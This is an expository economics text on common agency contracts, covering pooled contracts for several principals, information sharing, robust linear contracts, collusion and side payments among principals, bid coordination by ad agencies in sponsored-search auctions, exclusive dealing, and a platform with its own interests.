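Many identical principals can gain a lot by jointly paying the agent a single bonus if the proportions of good and bad results are close to those that efficient work would produce. With k principals, the bonus is k + 1 times the cost of one efficient job, which is only slightly more than the agent's total cost of doing all k jobs efficiently. The agent might slack on a few jobs without being noticed, but not on many. The share of welfare that the principals fail to capture shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The same method works with several types of principal if there are many of each.

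Finding the best joint contract can be much harder. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when there are many different principals, even if each job has only three actions and three outcomes. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every such case quickly. The problem is hard because payments add across jobs while probabilities multiply. A computer can find the best contract in a reasonable time when there are only a few principals, or many identical ones whose jobs have few actions and outcomes.

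A modest change to separate contracts may be enough. In some cases with many actions, two principals gain nearly the maximum even if the joint payment can differ from the sum of the separate payments by only a small percentage. The principals gain little if the difference is limited to a small fixed amount.

### Whether rivals want to share their results

Bhaskar and colleagues assume that the principals maximise their total gain. In *Information alliance in common agency*, Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues (2026) ask whether principals who each pursue their own gain would share their results. Their model also has two separate projects and a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. A principal can withhold its result but cannot falsify it.

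Sharing results makes no difference if each principal has its own agent, because a principal learns nothing about its agent's effort from the other project's result. If the principals share both an agent and their results, they get as much in their best equilibrium as they would by merging. In the example with probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, each principal pays the agent 2/5 if both projects succeed, and the principals keep 4/5 between them.

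The principal that shares information is the one that benefits. Suppose only principal B shares its result. Principal A can then pay the agent 1/3 whenever A's project succeeds, or 2/3 only when both projects succeed. Both schemes cost A the same on average, because B's project succeeds half the time. But the second also gives the agent a reason to work for B, so B can cut its own payment for success from 1/3 to 1/9.

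| | Neither shares | Only B shares | Both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| B keeps | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Each principal therefore does better by sharing, whether or not the other does. This assumes that the principals use shared results in the way that is best for them as a group. When only B shares, A gains nothing by rewarding double successes, so B has to rely on A's goodwill or an understanding between them.

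#### When sharing hurts

Sharing results can make both principals worse off, but it can also make both better off. Suppose effort on each project costs the agent 0.02 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. Without sharing, each principal pays 0.1 for success and keeps 0.36 on average. In the best equilibrium with sharing, each pays 0.17 only if both projects succeed and keeps 0.373 on average.

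But there is another equilibrium, in which each principal pays only if its own project succeeds and the other fails. Each payment then discourages the agent from working for the other principal, which has to pay more to compensate. Both offer 0.5 and keep only 0.28. In this example, the possible loss is several times the possible gain. Costa Lima and colleagues find that this equilibrium is worse than not sharing only when hard work succeeds less than half the time.

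Risk aversion can also make it harmful for principals to see one another's results. In the linear model discussed earlier, each principal who sees every result has a reason to insure the agent against the risk that the others' payments create, which weakens incentives. Limited cooperation can also leave principals worse off than acting independently, as in a 2001 model by Kevin Siqueira that Bhaskar and colleagues cite.

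These results concern separate jobs. When a single effort serves both principals, sharing information can help for a different reason. Costa Lima and colleagues describe a 2009 model by Maier and Ottaviani in which the agent is risk-averse and principals benefit mainly from receiving information. The result holds only if the principals differ in both their preferences and what they observe.

### Paying in proportion to results

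Principals need to know the odds quite precisely to use a contract that rewards double successes, but they may know only what each level of effort achieves on average. For that case, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, from April 2026, shows that for any set of contracts the principals might offer, there is a set of affine contracts that gives every principal at least as high a worst-case payoff. An affine contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate per unit of measured result. This result, unlike those on pooling, holds for common agency in the strict sense.

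The reason is easiest to see when results are a single number between 0 and 10. Suppose one principal pays a bonus of 3 if the result is at least 6, and another pays 0.2 per unit. A rate of 0.3 per unit would pay the same as the bonus at 0 and at 10. If results are always either 0 or 10, replacing the bonus with this rate changes neither the agent's pay nor its behaviour. The principals cannot rule out this pattern, so each principal's worst case under the bonus is no better than its payoff when results are always 0 or 10. When both principals pay constant rates, the agent's expected pay depends only on the average result, so each principal gets that same payoff whatever the pattern.

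With more than one measured result, the proof uses an effort level and a pattern of results for which an affine total payment equals what the original contracts pay the agent. It then splits that total among the principals so that each pays the same as before.

A guarantee for the worst case can lower a principal's payoff in other cases. Suppose effort e costs the agent e²/20 and the result always equals effort. The agent would exert 6 units to earn the bonus, but only 5 at the constant rates. A principal that knew this and valued each unit at more than 1.5 would prefer to pay the bonus.

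The theorem compares sets of contracts but does not show that any of them is an equilibrium. A principal might want to change its affine contract once the others have adopted theirs. The paper does prove that an equilibrium in linear contracts, which have no fixed amount, exists in the special case where the principals' values have no increasing returns to effort and the agent's cost is homogeneous. Homogeneous means that doubling every kind of effort always multiplies the cost by the same factor, as with e²/2.

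This is the equilibrium described earlier, in which effort falls with each additional principal. With a cost of e²/2 and values proportional to effort, welfare is 75% of the maximum with one principal, 56% with two and 17% with ten. A principal with a small stake may charge the agent for effort that it wants. If one principal gains 0.9 per unit of effort and another gains 0.1, the first pays 0.57 per unit and the second charges 0.23, so the agent receives a net 0.33 per unit.

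Linear pay also rules out any gain from pooling results because, as Bhaskar and colleagues note, a fixed share of the combined results equals the sum of the same share of each, which the principals could pay separately. Principals whose agent does separate jobs must therefore choose between pooling, which lets them keep more if they know the odds, and linear pay, which protects them if they do not.

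## Testing the arrangement for collusion, side deals and wrong assumptions

An arrangement can pass the formal checks and still fail in use, because the checks assume that each principal bids for itself, nobody pays the agent in secret, the estimated odds are right, everyone sees the outcome, and whoever runs the scheme follows its rules. Example C, with values between 2 and 6, passes the checks under Algorithm 1, which gives the agent 3 after failure and 5 after success.

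### Principals who agree on their bids

Principal 2 values success at 3. Suppose it bids 4 instead, while principal 1 stays honest.

| Average payment | Both honest | Principal 2 overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 pays | 2.5 | 2 |
| Principal 2 pays | 2 | 2 |
| Agent receives | 4.5 | 4 |

The agent still works but receives 0.5 less. Principal 1's payment includes the 0.5 that principal 2 and the agent together lose when the agent works. The false bid raises the declared value of the work to principal 2 from 0.5 to 1, which equals the agent's cost, so the payment no longer includes that loss.

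This is consistent with the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy, which holds the other bids fixed and shows that principal 2 cannot gain for itself by lying. But principal 2 loses nothing by lying either, so any share of principal 1's saving makes the lie worthwhile. The agreement is also easy to keep. The principals need to trust each other only about the payment between them, because principal 1's best bid is still the honest one and principal 2 would save nothing by going back to honesty.

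In this case, collusion only moves money from the agent to the principals, but in other cases it can also waste effort. Suppose success adds only 0.8 for each principal, so each would honestly bid 2 for failure and 2.8 for success. Work then adds 0.8 to their total value and costs 1, so the agent should shirk. If one principal exaggerated alone to get the agent to work, it would pay 0.6 more for a benefit of 0.4. But if both bid 4 for success, the agent works and each principal pays 2, the same as with honest bids. Each principal gains 0.4, the agent loses 1, and welfare falls by 0.2.

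For this kind of reason, Bierbrauer and Hellwig argue that schemes for funding public goods should withstand coalitions as well as individual lies.

Principals have less to gain from colluding when charges are lower. Under the cheapest contract for Example C, they pay 1.5 in total, and no set of bids can get the agent to work for less. The first pair of colluders would gain nothing, and the second pair would lose 0.2 each. This protection leaves the agent with 0.5 instead of 3.5, and it doesn't prevent all collusion. If success added 1.9 for one principal and nothing for the other, the agent should shirk, but the two could still gain 0.15 between them by exaggerating the value of success until the agent worked.

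### Evidence from advertising auctions

In an ordinary VCG auction, colluders lower their bids. If two bidders value an item at 10 and 7, the winner pays nothing when the loser agrees to bid zero. Colluding principals who share a result instead exaggerate how much they want it. In both cases, one party's false bid reduces what another pays.

Bidders can coordinate without meeting if they hire the same agency. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, model an agency that chooses its clients' bids to maximise their total profit, as long as no client would do better by leaving. In their main example, five advertisers compete for four slots, which attract 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. With honest bids, a VCG auction raises 96.

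Now suppose one agency bids for the first and third advertisers. It cuts the third advertiser's bid from 3 to just over 2, which is still enough to keep the third slot. Every advertiser keeps the same slot, but revenue falls to 86. The first advertiser saves 5, and so does the second, which is not a client.

The generalized second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click, does worse. It also raises 96 without the agency, but only 82 with it, because the second advertiser lowers its own bid in response. In other examples, it also gives slots to the wrong advertisers. VCG therefore performs better than its main rival when agencies bid, despite its reputation for vulnerability to collusion.

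Competition between agencies does not reliably help. If one agency represented every advertiser except the third, a generalized second-price auction would raise only 60, assuming an observer could not distinguish the agency's bids from competitive ones. Splitting its clients between two agencies, with the top two in one and the bottom two in the other, would raise revenue to 88. But if one agency had the first and fourth advertisers and the other had the second and fifth, no stable set of bids would exist.

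These results are theoretical, but Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, looked for the same behaviour in a search engine's records from 2010 and 2011. They studied 71 popular keywords for which one agency represented exactly two advertisers. A single auction cannot reveal careful coordination, because the agency's bids look like those of a competitor with lower values. A series of auctions can reveal it, because the search engine keeps changing the quality scores it uses to rank advertisements. A coordinating agency keeps adjusting its lower-ranked client's bid to the minimum that preserves that client's position, while a competing advertiser usually bids more.

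By this test, the agency coordinated its clients' bids for 39 of the 71 keywords (55%). For the 36 keywords with the milder form of coordination, competitive bidding would have raised revenue by at most 7.9% on average (confidence interval 5.3% to 10.4%). About three-quarters of the loss came from other advertisers lowering their bids in response. These were generalized second-price auctions, so the figures do not measure how much a VCG auction would lose. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) estimates that the average increase in concentration from agency mergers reduced a search platform's revenue by about 11%.

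A designer of a common agency contract could apply a similar test by checking whether a principal bids higher when a particular partner takes part. The designer cannot count on the law to prevent coordination. According to the 2023 study, it is generally legal in the United States and the European Union for an agency to coordinate its clients' bids, because the agency is an independent firm pursuing its own profit. This may not apply if the clients hired it to collude.

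Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, propose using software to predict which bidders are colluding. Their auction sells identical items at a single price, which it calculates from losing bids by presumed honest bidders. Presumed honest bidders can buy first, and suspects can buy whatever is left at the same price. If the predictions are right, nobody gains by lying, including the colluders. However, items may go to bidders who value them less than others do. Wrongly suspecting an honest bidder does more harm than missing a colluder.

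This method does not transfer easily to common agency. An auctioneer can make suspects wait for the leftover items, but principals who share one result all get it at the same time.

### Secret payments to the agent

Algorithm 1 gives the agent just enough incentive to work, so in Example C even a tiny secret reward for failure would make the agent shirk.

Whether a principal would want to offer a side deal depends on how the incentive payments are divided. Any division within the ceilings satisfies the formal conditions, including one in which principal 2 provides the whole incentive. In that case, principal 2 would pay 0.5 after failure and 2.5 after success, while principal 1 would pay a flat 2.5. Principal 2 values success only 1 more than failure but would pay 2 more for it, so it would prefer the project to fail. If it secretly promised the agent an extra 0.1 after failure, the agent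 would shirk. On average, principal 2 would gain 0.425 and principal 1 would lose 2.

The designer can remove this motive at no cost by having principal 1 provide the incentive instead.

| | Pays after failure | Pays after success | Keeps after failure | Keeps after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Principal 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both principals now prefer success, and their average payments are still 2.5 and 2. In general, no principal should pay a bonus for success that is larger than what success is worth to it.

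A principal that really loses from success would still have a reason to pay for failure. The auction-inspired contract removes that motive too, because each principal's payment rises and falls by exactly as much as its bid, so an honest principal ends up with the same amount whatever the outcome. But if principal 1's payments followed its bid in this way and still averaged 2.5, principal 1 would collect 0.5 from the agent after a failure, which limited liability forbids.

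The designer can also require the agent to disclose all its income from the principals, or forbid it to take money outside the platform. The 1986 remedies that use an outsider or an intermediary already depend on such a ban. But someone has to enforce the ban, and a secret payment may leave no trace except an unexpectedly low success rate.

#### Exclusive dealing

A stricter safeguard is to let the agent work for only one principal. In Example C, principal 1 and the agent could produce welfare of 4 on their own, compared with 6.75 when principal 2 takes part. If principal 2 gets nothing when it is left out, exclusivity lowers welfare by 2.75, which is more than the 1.5 lost when a secret payment makes the agent shirk.

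*Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) examines when exclusivity is worthwhile for manufacturers who sell through a retailer. Suppose the joint profit is 10 if the retailer sells only manufacturer A's product, 8 if it sells only B's, and 11 if it sells both. In the equilibrium that is best for the manufacturers, the retailer sells both products. Each manufacturer gets what it adds to the joint profit, which is 3 for A and 1 for B, and the retailer keeps 7.

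If conflict between the manufacturers' offers reduced the joint profit of carrying both products from 11 to 9, the retailer would deal only with A. A would then get 2, B would get nothing, and the retailer would keep 8. The parties therefore choose the arrangement with the highest joint profit after subtracting the loss caused by separate offers. When the retailer is risk-averse and its effort is hidden, exclusivity arises if this loss exceeds the benefit of carrying both products.

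Exclusivity can also harm people outside the agreement. A manufacturer may use it to keep a rival too small to compete in another market, which harms retailers there. American courts have historically been hard on exclusive dealing. In 1922, a court struck down a contract that stopped a Boston shop from selling rival dress patterns, because it feared local monopolies. But Bernheim and Whinston find that a ban may lead firms to get the same result less efficiently, for example through quantity discounts. When effort is hidden, a ban can reduce welfare even where nobody would have chosen exclusivity.

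### Wrong estimates of the odds

In Example C, everyone believes that work succeeds with probability 0.75. Suppose the true figure is 0.70. Work then raises the chance of success by 0.45 instead of 0.5, so with an extra 2 paid for success, working raises the agent's average pay by only 0.9. This is less than the 1 that work costs, so the agent shirks.

Welfare would have been 6.5 if the agent had worked. An error of 0.05 has reduced it by 1.25, to 5.25. The agent still receives 3.5 on average for doing nothing. The success rate falls to 25%, not to 70%.

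A secret payment or a higher cost than expected would produce the same drop. The principals could tell the causes apart by watching the agent work on a sample of jobs. If about 70% succeed, the estimate was wrong. If about 75% succeed, the principals should look for another payer or a higher cost.

Principals usually protect themselves by adding a margin to the incentive payment. The first column of the table lists possible probabilities of success when the agent works, and the table shows the extra payment for success that would be enough at each one. The last column gives the average cost if the true probability is 0.75 and the agent receives nothing after failure.

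| Lowest chance of success with work | Extra pay needed for success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.22 | 1.67 |
| 0.65 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Allowing for a probability of 0.70 costs 0.17 under the cheapest contract. Under Algorithm 1 it costs the principals nothing extra, because they already pay their ceilings and the designer can shift some of the flat payments to payments for success. But for a contract to work whatever the two principals bid, each must value every outcome at 0.83 or more, instead of 0.75.

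A margin does not correct every effect of the error. Algorithm 1 would still prescribe work whenever the declared gains from success add up to at least 2, although work is worthwhile only when they reach 2.22. If the agent can choose among several levels of effort, too large a margin may lead it to work harder than is efficient. Paying in proportion to results does not help either, because even the principals' estimate of the average result is wrong.

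### Outcomes that some principals cannot see

Alon and colleagues assume that everyone learns the outcome. Suppose principal 2 cannot tell whether the project succeeded. If the platform relies on the agent's report, the agent can shirk, report success every time and collect 5. If it relies on principal 1, who pays less after failure, principal 1 has reason to falsely report failure. A principal might notice the agent's lies if the reported successes did not match the benefits it received, and the agent would notice if principal 1 lied.

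Only the incentive part of each payment depends on the outcome, so principal 1, who sees the outcome, can provide the whole incentive while principal 2 pays a flat 2. The same division removed the motive for a secret payment, and it adds no cost here. It would fail if principal 1's ceiling were below 1.5, the incentive's average cost. The agent also needs some proof of success in case principal 1 denies it.

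Otherwise, the designer can pay an independent party to verify the result and disclose it to everyone, though this may reveal business secrets to rivals.

### A platform with interests of its own

Someone has to collect the bids and calculate the payments. Alon and colleagues say that online labour platforms usually treat welfare as a primary concern. A platform that cared more about its own income could abuse the rule by inventing a bidder.

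Suppose the platform adds a fictitious third principal to Example C, with bids of 5 for failure and 2 for success. Declared welfare is now the same whether the agent works or shirks, so by the usual convention the agent still works. But work appears to harm the third principal, and the real principals have to pay for that harm. Principal 1's average payment rises from 2.5 to 4 and principal 2's from 2 to 2.5. Both still expect to gain from taking part, so neither has a reason to leave. If the agent cannot see the bids, the platform can pay the agent the same as before and keep the extra 2.

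In the game that Alon and colleagues describe, the agent sees the bids, so it can check that it receives everything due to it, including an average of 2 from the invented principal. The trick would then lose the platform money. But the agent could invent the principal itself. It would pay that 2 to itself and collect 2 more from the real principals. The platform therefore has to verify who the bidders are, as well as let the agent see the bids. If the principals also see the bids, those who collude can check that their partners have kept their promises.

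Platforms may also respond to collusion in ways that serve themselves. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Decarolis and Rovigatti's study, some platforms are considering offering their own bidding software to advertisers, who could then bypass the agencies. This could restore competition between bids, but the platform would be advising the same firms that pay it. Decarolis warns that such integration could help platforms keep their monopoly power.
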